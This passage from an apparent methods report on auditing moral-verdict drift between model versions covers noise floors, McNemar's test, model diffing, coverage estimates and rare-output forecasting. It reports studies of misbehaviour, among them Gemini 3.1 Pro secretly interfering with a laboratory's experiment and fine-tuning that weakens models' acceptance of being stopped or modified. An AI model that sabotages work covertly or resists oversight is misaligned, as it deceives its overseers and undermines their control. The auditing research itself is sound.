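If a model changes its verdict on one rewording in a hundred, an auditor who tries 392 rewordings will almost certainly find one that changes it. A search that uses earlier results to choose what to try next may need far fewer attempts. A search's success rate therefore depends on how many rewordings the auditor can try and how skilled they are, as well as on the model.

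The rate also depends on how the flips are spread across dilemmas. Suppose one model always flips on 20% of dilemmas and never on the rest, while another has a 20% chance of flipping on each attempt at any dilemma. Both flip on 20% of single attempts. With 49 attempts per dilemma, the search succeeds on 20% of dilemmas for the first model, but on nearly all of them for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made a model's replies more random: the success rate for single replies stayed at about 20% over most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose.

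Errors by the judge model distort both kinds of figure. If 2% of verdicts have really reversed, and the judge detects 90% of those reversals but wrongly reports a reversal in 5% of the other cases, the measured reversal rate will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%. Nearly three quarters of the reported reversals would be false. The judge's error rates can also differ between the models being tested, so using the same judge for both versions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

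Chouldechova and colleagues accept searching as a way to show that a failure is possible. To estimate how often it happens, the auditor has to define a population of cases and draw from it without looking at the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) does this by comparing two models on the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. A sample of that size can still miss rare changes that a search would find.

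Lynch and colleagues used Petri to find striking failures, then fixed each scenario and ran it 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the laboratory's experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them in secret. Ten of the other models never interfered in secret, but with 20 runs each, the 95% confidence interval for each model's rate of secret interference still reaches about 16%. The figures describe how often each model misbehaves in that scenario, not in real use. They also can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers developed the scenario largely on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different scenario might have exposed failures in another model.

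The same bias arises when an auditor runs a separate search on each version. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people adjust their requests to a model's replies, so changing the model also changes the prompts it receives. An auditing model that adapts to replies will also give the two versions different tests. The auditor can avoid this by combining the cases from both searches and testing both versions on all of them. The share of reversals in that set still does not measure how often they occur among ordinary cases.

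An auditor can also use a case found by the search to decide where to sample more closely. For example, if the model reverses its verdict at 5 animals, testing every number from 1 to 15 might show that the reversal extends from 3 to 10. The search can't reveal how many users this affects, because that depends on how often they ask about experiments of that size.

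## Comparing two versions of a model on the same new cases

Directly comparing the old and new versions of a model can reveal a coherent change in its values that consistency checks can miss. The auditor gives both versions the same new dilemmas and counts how often the verdict reverses. Nobody needs to know the right verdicts, because the old version's verdicts serve as the reference.

### Old against old, then old against new

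The auditor first puts every case to the old version twice, in fresh conversations, to measure the noise floor for this set of cases. The new version then answers the same cases twice, because its noise floor may differ. The question, answer format, reasoning setting and judge model stay the same throughout.

Small differences in the set-up can look like an effect of the update. Madur found that turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 9% of scenarios for Qwen3.5, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for the Claude and Gemini models. Kaplan found that one unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The auditor should therefore run both versions on the same server where possible and alternate between them, which also guards against a model changing while its name stays the same.

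Similar totals are not enough to show that a model's verdicts are stable. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. Of the seven verdicts that changed, four must have moved away from rejection and three toward it.

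### Net shift and gross change

Suppose an auditor compares two versions on 1,000 independent cases. The new version changes 60 verdicts from "permissible" to "wrong" and 30 from "wrong" to "permissible". The net shift is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points towards "wrong". The gross change is (60 + 30)/1,000, or 9% of verdicts.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no data, shows whether the net shift could be chance. It uses only the cases that reversed. If the update changed nothing, a reversal is equally likely to go either way, even when the model is noisy. With b reversals in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

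(b − c)²/(b + c) = (60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10.

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002).

The test does not detect reversals that cancel each other out, so the auditor also has to compare the gross change with the noise floor, which in this table is the average for the two versions.

| Noise floor | Reversals to "wrong" | Reversals to "permissible" | McNemar's statistic | Likely explanation |
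|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60 | 30 | 10 | Real reversals, more of them towards "wrong" |
| 9% | 60 | 30 | 10 | A slight lean towards "wrong", mostly on close cases |
| 4% | 45 | 45 | 0 | Real reversals that cancel out |
| 9% | 45 | 45 | 0 | Noise |

In the second row, the versions disagree no more often than each disagrees with itself, yet the net shift is real. If the chance of a "wrong" verdict rose by 3 points on every case, disagreement between the versions would exceed the noise floor by only 0.03², or 0.09 points. The auditor could report the shift in the average but could not trust any single reversal. In the third row, a report of the net shift alone would miss the change. Auditors should therefore publish the reversals in each direction, as *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) does for models whose moral judgments changed after a user disagreed.

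An excess of 5 points, as in the first and third rows, could come from complete reversals on 50 of the 1,000 cases or from a change of about 22 points in the chance of "wrong" on all of them. Ten or more runs on a sample of cases would show which.

Using the same cases for both versions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the old version judges the action wrong in half the cases. If each version answered its own random set of 1,000 cases, the margin of error on the change in that share would be about 4.4 percentage points, too wide to detect a change of 3 points. With shared cases, the margin is about 1.9 points. Separate sets would have to be more than five times as large to reach the same precision.

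McNemar's test treats the cases as independent, but variants of the same dilemma are not. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A factor of three would reduce the statistic here from 10 to 3.3 and raise the p-value to about 0.07. Resampling whole dilemmas, with all their variants, to calculate the margin of error accounts for this correlation.

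### An instrument tested on known doses of harmful data

A comparison that finds no change is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan built a drift test that measures the size of change it could miss. Thirty questions test for self-interest, or whether the model declines resources or access its task doesn't need. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six paraphrases, and a classifier model labels every answer as aligned or not. A third set contains 35 harmful requests.

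Kaplan began with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Across 40 model set-ups, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the tested models and only 2% to 16% from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better classifier.

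The smallest detectable drift is the change that the test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. By the same formula, the comparison of 1,000 moral cases with 90 reversals would detect a net shift of about 2.7 points 80% of the time.

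To check that the test could find real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan compared each resulting model with a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

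| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable drift until 90% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models drifted by 15 points when 50% of the data was harmful and by 30 points at 75%. In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift at 75% from 21 points to 5. Kaplan found little sign that the model reasoned its way to a misaligned position and then concealed it, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2% of replies.

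The 90% threshold may not hold elsewhere, because these were two small models trained on deliberately bad data, with only one training run at each dose from 90% to 99%. It is more certain that a comparison made with reasoning on describes only that setting, which matters because users or operators may turn reasoning off.

An overall score can also miss drift that affects only some kinds of behaviour. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score for seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and the score for acceptance of oversight by about 16. Even if the other five scores had not moved, the average would have fallen by only about 5 points. The run was small, and the fall in self-interest shrank to 12 points with new questions. A larger run might have detected the change in the overall score, but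 that score still would not have shown which kinds of behaviour had changed.

### What carries over to dilemmas without agreed answers

Kaplan included a question only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute which answer was aligned. The questions are therefore similar to an anchor set, but measured far more carefully.

Most of the method works without agreed answers. The auditor can replace the share of aligned answers with the share of "permissible" verdicts and keep the same null test, paired cases and calculation of the smallest detectable drift. The auditor can also use known doses. For example, they could fine-tune copies of the model on advice that increasingly favours keeping patients' confidences, and find the smallest dose that the comparison detects.

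Unlike a fall in Kaplan's score, a fall in the share of "permissible" verdicts doesn't mean that the model got worse. Reversals in opposite directions also matter more here, because neither direction is a correction. A model might become stricter about broken promises and more lenient about harm to animals without changing the overall share. The auditor should therefore report both the gross change and the results for each kind of conflict.

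Precision will probably be lower too. Kaplan's most precise results came from a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, but contested dilemmas are often close calls. On the noisier models, detecting a drift of 5 points would have taken 50 to 140 questions for each kind of behaviour.

Kaplan argues that a judge model's biases cancel out if they are the same for both versions. They are more likely to be the same when the judge only records which course of action an answer recommends, but people should still check a sample of the judge's labels for each version.

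### Which stage of training moves a model's stances

Comparing versions saved during training can show when a change happened. Bhatia and colleagues asked such versions 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. Each version answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic. Drift magnitude is how much the average probability of a stance changes from the start to the end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

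Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, had the largest effect on the models' stances. The models took on the stance of their fine-tuning data. Among examples related to the test questions, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

The next stage is usually preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it changes stances very little with standard datasets, because the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values, but their figures only partly support this. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13. But on climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with the training method PPO and by 0.27 with another, SimPO. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 rise on immigration after fine-tuning on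 Alpaca.

The researchers then built a dataset that paired each prompt with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When training rewarded the supportive answers, support on immigration rose by 0.53 with a method called DPO, by 0.15 with SimPO and not at all with PPO, which penalises departures from the earlier model. Developers can therefore check whether the preferred and rejected answers differ in stance before deciding how closely to test this stage.

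The experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and measured stances on public issues, which are only a rough guide to verdicts on particular dilemmas. Still, the results suggest running the paired comparison after each training stage. If the verdicts reverse during fine-tuning and stay reversed, the developer knows to examine the fine-tuning data.

### Changes across released generations

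Outsiders can usually compare only released models. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in each of 116 short scenarios. For almost every company, larger and more capable models differed more from the average ratings of an American sample. These models gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Kirgis warns that the sample of questions and answers is small and that the study can't show which part of training caused the differences.

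Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations of four open model lines on trustworthiness benchmarks. Across 36,000 decisions, scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than expected if nothing had changed. A score for one generation is therefore a poor substitute for testing the next. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values expressed by GPT, Qwen and Llama models also became more tightly clustered over successive generations.

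Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, found mostly stable moral profiles within and across models from six platforms. A profile can stay stable even when individual judgments reverse, if the reversals cancel out.

Kaplan also cites a 2026 study by M. Z. Naser that tracked moral values across released versions of 14 models. According to Kaplan, this study and several similar ones don't report how small a change they could detect. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a stable result means that a model's values stayed the same or that the test missed a small change.

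### Discovering differences that nobody specified

A count of reversals shows how many verdicts changed but not what the changes have in common. Researchers can look for such patterns automatically by comparing the two versions' full answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. Their first method used a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives more dangerous advice". A second method used a sparse autoencoder to find features that appeared more often in one model's answers. A judge model then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

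Both methods detected harmful advice in a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The resulting hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. Neither method found the trait planted in a second model, an assumption that the user was a woman. Instead, both reported shorter and less detailed answers, which were a real side effect of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers and that few of the prompts were suited to bringing it out.

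The same failure can occur in a moral audit. If a new version gives less weight to promises, ordinary prompts will probably not reveal it, because they seldom involve promises. Running the same method on generated dilemmas would provide more chances to detect the change. When Kempf and colleagues compared two revisions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on ordinary prompts, they found differences in style, such as tables appearing in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%.

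In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had more success with planted traits. Their program groups prompts by topic and uses about 20 pairs of answers from each group to propose one difference between the models. A judge then scores new answers with the model names hidden. The program recovered all 36 planted personas in each of four runs. But the researchers planted the personas with an explicit instruction, and counted a run as successful if the right persona showed up in any of up to 35 groups. A slight change in moral weights would be much harder to find.

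A program that proposes many differences will also propose false ones. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested automated methods that look for patterns in one model's behaviour. Without error control, the false discovery rate (the expected share of reported patterns that are false) ranged from 40% to 95%.

Their basic remedy is to spend half the queries on proposing patterns and the other half on testing them. Each test gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the pattern is false. To keep the false discovery rate at or below α among K proposed patterns, the auditor ranks the e-values and reports the top k, where k is the largest number for which

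k × (kth largest e-value)/K ≥ 1/α.

With 20 patterns and a limit of 10%, a pattern needs an e-value of at least 200 to pass alone, but five can pass together if each has an e-value of at least 40. This correction brought the rate down to about the 10% target but reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. The researchers' own method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss by letting the number of patterns depend on what the search finds. Auditors who test many kinds of dilemma separately for drift need a similar correction, since 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average.

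Some changes never appear in the collected answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token, which can reveal the effects of fine-tuning even when the text is unrelated to the fine-tuning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models' internal activity. Its method found a feature in a Qwen model linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in a Llama model linked to claims of American superiority, though neither was specified in advance. In a simulation, the method also produced more false alarms than the standard one.

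Outside auditors of closed models usually lack the access these methods need. A change inside the model also may not reflect a change in its moral judgments. Kaplan measured activity associated with power-seeking and found that fine-tuning on correct medical advice shifted it about twice as far as later fine-tuning on harmful content did, even though the correct advice had not made the model's answers less aligned. Internal differences are better used to decide which dilemmas to test next.

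### Sorting the reversals

A reversal can come from a measurement fault, a change in the model's factual beliefs, or a change in its moral judgment. In *The Hard Part Is ∆*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) suggest asking whether better measurement would make a conflict between values disappear. Asking the same question about each reversal is a good way to start sorting them.

Chance is the simplest explanation to test. With a noise floor of 4%, it could account for roughly 40 of the 90 reversals in the example. The auditor should rerun all 90 cases about ten times on each version and set aside those where the difference disappears. The auditor should then test the remaining cases with a different question form, because an update can change how a model responds to a particular wording.

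*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) investigated such a case. In the earlier study of the trolley problem, o1-mini answered yes to pulling the lever far more often than GPT-4o, and the researchers attributed the difference to o1-mini's reasoning. Himmelreich repeated the test with newer reasoning models and several versions of the question. GPT-4o answered yes to the original question, "Should I pull the lever?", only 14% of the time, but 69% of its answers were refusals or took no clear position. When the prompt described the situation instead of just naming the problem, GPT-4o answered yes every time, much like the reasoning models.

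The apparent moral difference was therefore mostly a difference in willingness to answer. This was not true of the footbridge problem, where, given a full description, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 said yes to pushing the man 71% and 43% of the time, and GPT-4o never did. Auditors should count refusals and unclear answers separately, so that a case one version stops answering isn't counted as a reversal.

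A reversal that survives these tests may still reflect a change in the model's factual estimates. In the animal example, suppose the weight w is the probability that the animals suffer multiplied by the weight given to an animal that does suffer. The old version's 0.5 is 1 × 0.5. The new version's 0.1 could be 0.2 × 0.5, if it now assigns a lower probability to their suffering, or 1 × 0.1, if it gives their suffering less weight. The auditor can distinguish the two by stating in the case that the animals certainly suffer.

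| Model | Harm to five animals | Same case, with suffering stated as certain |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2.5, wrong | 2.5, wrong |
| New version, doubts that they suffer | 0.5, permissible | 2.5, wrong |
| New version, cares less about suffering | 0.5, permissible | 0.5, permissible |

If the two versions give the same verdict once the auditor states the fact, the reversal probably came from a change in factual beliefs. For the doctor whose patient has an infection, the auditor could state how easily the infection spreads and whether it is treatable. Asking each version about these facts separately would show whether their beliefs differ.

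The method can fail if a model doesn't fully accept a stated fact that it would otherwise doubt, or if a dilemma depends on facts the auditor didn't think to state. Some beliefs are also hard to classify as factual or moral. For example, whether an embryo is a person is partly a moral question. The auditor should mark reversals that depend on such beliefs as unresolved.

The remaining reversals probably reflect moral change, and their pattern can make that more convincing. If the new version gives less weight to promises, the reversals should mostly involve promises and be most common when the two options differ in little else. The model's own explanations are weaker evidence, because they can change when the verdict doesn't. In Madur's comparison of reasoning on and off, GPT-5.5 changed the ethical framework it named in 11% of scenarios but its verdict in only 6%.

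### Why the comparison can't say which version is right

The calculation favours neither version, since swapping the labels "old" and "new" would turn a shift of +3 points into −3 but leave the gross change at 9% and McNemar's statistic at 10. *ARGORA* (2026) uses the same test on answers already labelled correct or incorrect, so the test can show whether a procedure corrects more errors than it introduces. It can't show this for contested dilemmas, which have no such labels.

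An outside reference such as public opinion doesn't settle which version is better either. Kirgis found that more capable models judged disloyalty less severely than the American sample did. Whether that is an improvement depends on the disputed question of how much loyalty should count.

People therefore have to review the reversals. They should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote which, so that they don't favour the old version out of habit or the new one because it is newer. The developer also has to check whether it intended the change, since a deliberate reversal is not value drift. If the reviewers agree that the new verdict is a mistake, the developer has a specific fault to correct. If they disagree, the developer has to decide whether to accept the new verdict, and should record who decided and why.

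## Estimating how much each method covers

A test's coverage is the share of a stated population of cases, or of kinds of case, that it gives information about. A test can cover nearly all of one population and almost none of another.

### Coverage of what?

An auditor can state coverage as the share of expected use the tests cover, the share of listed kinds of case they cover, or the number of untested verdicts each tested case settles.

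Weighting questions by expected use means counting each one as often as users ask it. If the test cases are a random sample of real requests, the results show roughly how many users a change will affect. But a rare request hardly affects the results, however much harm a wrong answer to it could do.

A list gives rare and common kinds of case the same weight. The 3,307 values that Zhang and colleagues used to generate dilemmas form

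3,307 × 3,306 ÷ 2 = 5,466,471

pairs, so their 150,000 sampled pairs cover about 2.7% of the total. The same sample covers practically every single value, because each value appears in about 91 of the sampled pairs. There are also about 6 billion triples, and dilemmas written for two values don't cover these systematically. Yet real dilemmas often involve three. A doctor who has promised to keep a patient's infection secret has to weigh confidentiality, the promise and other people's health.

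The percentage also depends on how finely the list divides the cases. Sorting the values into 50 groups of similar size would leave only 1,275 pairs of groups, and the same dilemmas would cover each pair dozens of times. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the values with different subject topics to broaden the test. Using 20 topics would give about 109 million combinations, of which 150,000 dilemmas would cover 0.14%. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the list, and is most useful for finding kinds of cases that a test left out. Even a covered pair may need many more dilemmas, since a model that puts public safety before privacy in an epidemic may not do so in a case about a stolen bicycle.

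How much a method covers depends on what the auditor assumes about cases similar to the ones tested. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) discusses why the computer scientist John Rushby saw little reason to extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones in software. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour varies continuously, but software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs.

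Moral verdicts seem to lie somewhere in between. In the earlier example, the old version of the model permits harming two animals and condemns harming three. If harming more animals is never better, those two verdicts settle all hundred cases from N = 1 to N = 100. Without that assumption, they settle only N = 2 and N = 3. A verdict can fail to extend even to a similar case, as when a new point of view flipped verdicts in the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. An auditor who claims that a verdict extends to other cases should state the rule that justifies this and check it on a random sample of those cases.

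### What a test with no reversals can rule out

Suppose an auditor compares two versions of a model on n random cases and finds no reversals. If the true reversal rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 random cases produce no reversals, the reversal rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. At a million queries a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 reversals daily. Lowering the limit to one a day would take about three million cases with no reversals. As Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a random sample of n cases almost always finds nothing when the rate is far below 1/n, so sampling can't distinguish a tiny rate from one billions of times smaller.

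The limit applies only to the population from which the cases came. At the rate Poole and Jahanbakhsh found, a million conversations would include about 2,300 requests for advice involving a conflict between values. If the auditor had drawn all 3,000 cases from such requests, a limit of 0.1% would allow only two or three reversals among the 2,300. The test would not measure reversals in the other 997,700 conversations.

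Noise will usually produce some apparent reversals, so the limit holds only if none of them survive retesting. If the procedure misses a fifth of real reversals, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The limit also covers only changes that the test can recognise, a point Böhme makes about software vulnerabilities. For example, finding no contradictions in 3,000 groups of cases puts an upper limit on the rate of contradictions, but not on the rate of coherent changes in values.

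In the animal example, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 reversed the verdict for every N from 3 to 10. If the auditor draws N evenly from 1 to 100, 8% of cases reverse, and a random sample of 36 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.95). Other distributions of N give very different figures for the same change.

| Range from which N is drawn evenly | Cases that reverse | Random cases needed to find one with 95% probability |
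|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 40% | 6 |
| 1 to 100 | 8% | 36 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.8% | 373 |

The reversal is equally large in all three rows, but the number of users it affects varies. An auditor can't tell which row applies without knowing how many animals users will ask about.

### The chance of a new kind of reversal

Most tests find some reversals, and the auditor then needs to know how likely it is that other kinds remain undiscovered. Suppose the auditor sorts the reversals from 10,000 random cases into kinds, such as "promise to a relative" or "harm to a few animals", and 40 of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case shows a new kind of reversal is

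(kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of cases) = 40/10,000 = 0.4%.

To see why this works, we can remove each case in turn and look for its kind among the other 9,999, counting all cases with no reversal as one very common kind. Exactly 40 cases have no match, so 0.4% of the cases would have shown something new if they had come last. The next case comes from the same population, so its chance of showing something new should be about the same.

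The estimate is the chance that the next verdict reveals a new kind of reversal. The chance of any reversal may be higher, because most reversals may be of known kinds. The estimate depends on how the auditor sorts reversals into kinds. If the test found 900 reversals, the estimate would be 9% if the auditor treated each one as its own kind, and zero if the auditor treated them all as one kind. The auditor should therefore decide how to sort reversals before seeing the results.

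I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues apply it to invented facts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training.

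Kalai and colleagues also state a general guarantee. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N independent cases differs from the true chance by no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the guaranteed margin is about 5 percentage points. The true value behind the 0.4% estimate is therefore guaranteed only to be between zero and about 5.5%. The usual error is much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for any number of kinds with any frequencies. Reducing the guaranteed margin to half a point would take about a million cases.

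### How software testing adopted the idea

Software testers face a similar problem when a long test finds no bugs. They often use a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates huge numbers of inputs, and have to decide when to stop it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed borrowing methods from ecology. Ecologists who collect insects in a rain forest catch common species many times and miss many rare ones, so they have long used the number of species they catch only once or twice to estimate how many they missed. In Böhme's version, each test input corresponds to an insect, and the part of the program it runs corresponds to the insect's species.

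If no input has caused a crash so far, the chance that the next input causes one is at most about the chance that it reaches new code. Böhme tested the approach on six programs with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with longer tests.

The same methods can estimate whether more testing is worth the cost. In the example above, suppose that 20 kinds of reversal appeared exactly twice. A standard formula from ecology puts the number of undiscovered kinds at

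(kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice) = 40²/(2 × 20) = 40.

By Böhme's extrapolation formulas, another 10,000 cases would reveal about 25 of the kinds not yet found and reduce the chance of a new kind in the next case from 0.4% to about 0.15%. An auditor could compare that gain with the price of the extra cases.

### How reliable the estimates proved

Estimates of the total number of kinds have done badly on large programs. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) tested seven estimation methods, including the ecological formula above. After a fuzzer had run for one day on the video program ffmpeg, it had reached 15,296 blocks of code, and the highest estimate of the total was 17,237. After a week, it had reached 22,555. The researchers call such estimates "false peaks", after the points that climbers mistake for the summit.

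In simulations that sampled from a fixed distribution with a known total, the estimates eventually came within 3% of that total. But they were not useful until the test was about a tenth of the length needed to find everything. An auditor should therefore treat the estimate of 40 undiscovered kinds as a rough minimum. A claim such as "we have found 75% of all kinds of reversal" would need much stronger evidence.

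The chance of finding something new is easier to estimate, but the basic formula can give an estimate that is far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program. One unusual input reaches a long stretch of new code, which raises the number of code blocks seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs so far gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Their correction counts the inputs that reach at least one such block, and there are three, so the estimate is 3%.

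A single dilemma can also show several kinds of reversal. If the 40 kinds seen once came from only 25 cases, the corrected estimate would be 0.25%. On eight real programs, the corrected estimate's error was typically about a fifth of the basic formula's. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to one in 10,000 after about 5.5 hours. The corrected estimate reached that level about 20 minutes later, and the basic estimate had still not reached it after 24 hours.

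For the four programs with known bugs, even the corrected estimate overstated the chance of finding a bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, because most new code contains no bugs. An audit would overstate its chance of finding a new kind of reversal in the same way if it counted new kinds of dilemma instead.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applies the idea to a program's users. It treats each beta tester's report as a random draw from users' experience. If s defects each appear in exactly one of n reports, the paper uses s/n as an upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect nobody has reported. Counting users suits a release decision because one fault on the sign-in page affects more people than ten in an obscure menu.

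But s/n is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true chance was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of individual samples. With 100 reports, that figure rose to 89%, but in about 89% of samples all 20 defects had already appeared, so the true chance was zero and the estimate could not be too low. In nearly all the other samples, it must have been too low. An auditor should therefore report a margin of error with s/n and not present it as a safe maximum. The estimate also applies only to the version tested. If a developer retrains the model to correct the reversals, the auditor needs new cases to estimate the risk for the retrained model.

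Researchers still lack good ways to check estimates of maximum coverage on large programs, because nobody knows the true value. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) planned to test 12 estimators on artificial programs whose maximum is known. For real programs, they proposed changing how much time counts as one sample, which should hardly affect a sound estimate. An auditor could similarly group the same dilemmas into batches of 10 and then of 50. If the estimated number of kinds changes a lot, the estimate is unreliable.

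### Why guided search breaks the assumption

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each case is drawn independently from the same population. A guided search breaks this assumption because it uses earlier answers to choose later cases. Suppose it finds one reversal about promises and then generates five variations on it. That kind of reversal no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate falls, even though the variations give no information about other kinds.

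In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias. As the search finds better starting points, its chance of reaching a particular error rises, so the earlier results understate what it will find later. One remedy counts only the inputs generated since the search last added a starting point. Another makes a separate estimate for each starting point and weights it by how often the search uses that point. Lee and Böhme report that separate estimates work better and that the first remedy sometimes still gives figures that are too low.

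Even an accurate estimate of this kind predicts only what the search will find next. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that how often a fuzzer reaches a defect depends on how it generates inputs. That rate may have little to do with how often users reach the defect. Similarly, the success rate of a search for reversed verdicts depends on how the search generates cases, and may have little to do with how often users encounter such reversals.

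Reweighting can solve this problem if the auditor knows how likely the search was to choose each case. Suppose the auditor in the animal example suspects that reversals happen mostly at small numbers, and draws half the cases from N = 1 to 10 and half from N = 11 to 100. Each number up to 10 then comes up in 5% of draws instead of 1%, so each reversal in that range should count as one fifth of a reversal. About 40% of the draws will show a reversal, and dividing by five gives the correct rate of 8%. With 100 draws, the margin of error is about 1.9 points, compared with 5.3 for draws spread evenly across the range.

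Wu and Hilton used this technique, called importance sampling, to estimate how often small language models produce particular words. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling gave better estimates than either ordinary sampling or extrapolation from the models' internal activity. But the inputs were strings of tokens chosen independently, with known probabilities. When a language model rewrites a dilemma, the auditor usually doesn't know how likely that version was to appear in the search or in real use, so they can't calculate the weights.

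### Forecasting rare answers

A random test can contain early signs of an answer that has not yet appeared. If a model calls an act permissible in one run out of 10,000, a single run will almost certainly miss that answer, but testers can still measure its probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast how a model will behave across many more queries than were tested.

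For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows a specified behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that, for large n,

log(−log Q(n)) = c − d × log n,

where c and d are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

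Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new version will ever say that a doctor may sell a patient's records. This invented example fits the line to two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic simple. One test case in 100 has at least a 0.01% (10⁻⁴) probability of getting that answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% (10⁻³) probability. The size of the exponent therefore falls from 4 to 3, which is three quarters of its earlier value. The forecast assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of cases.

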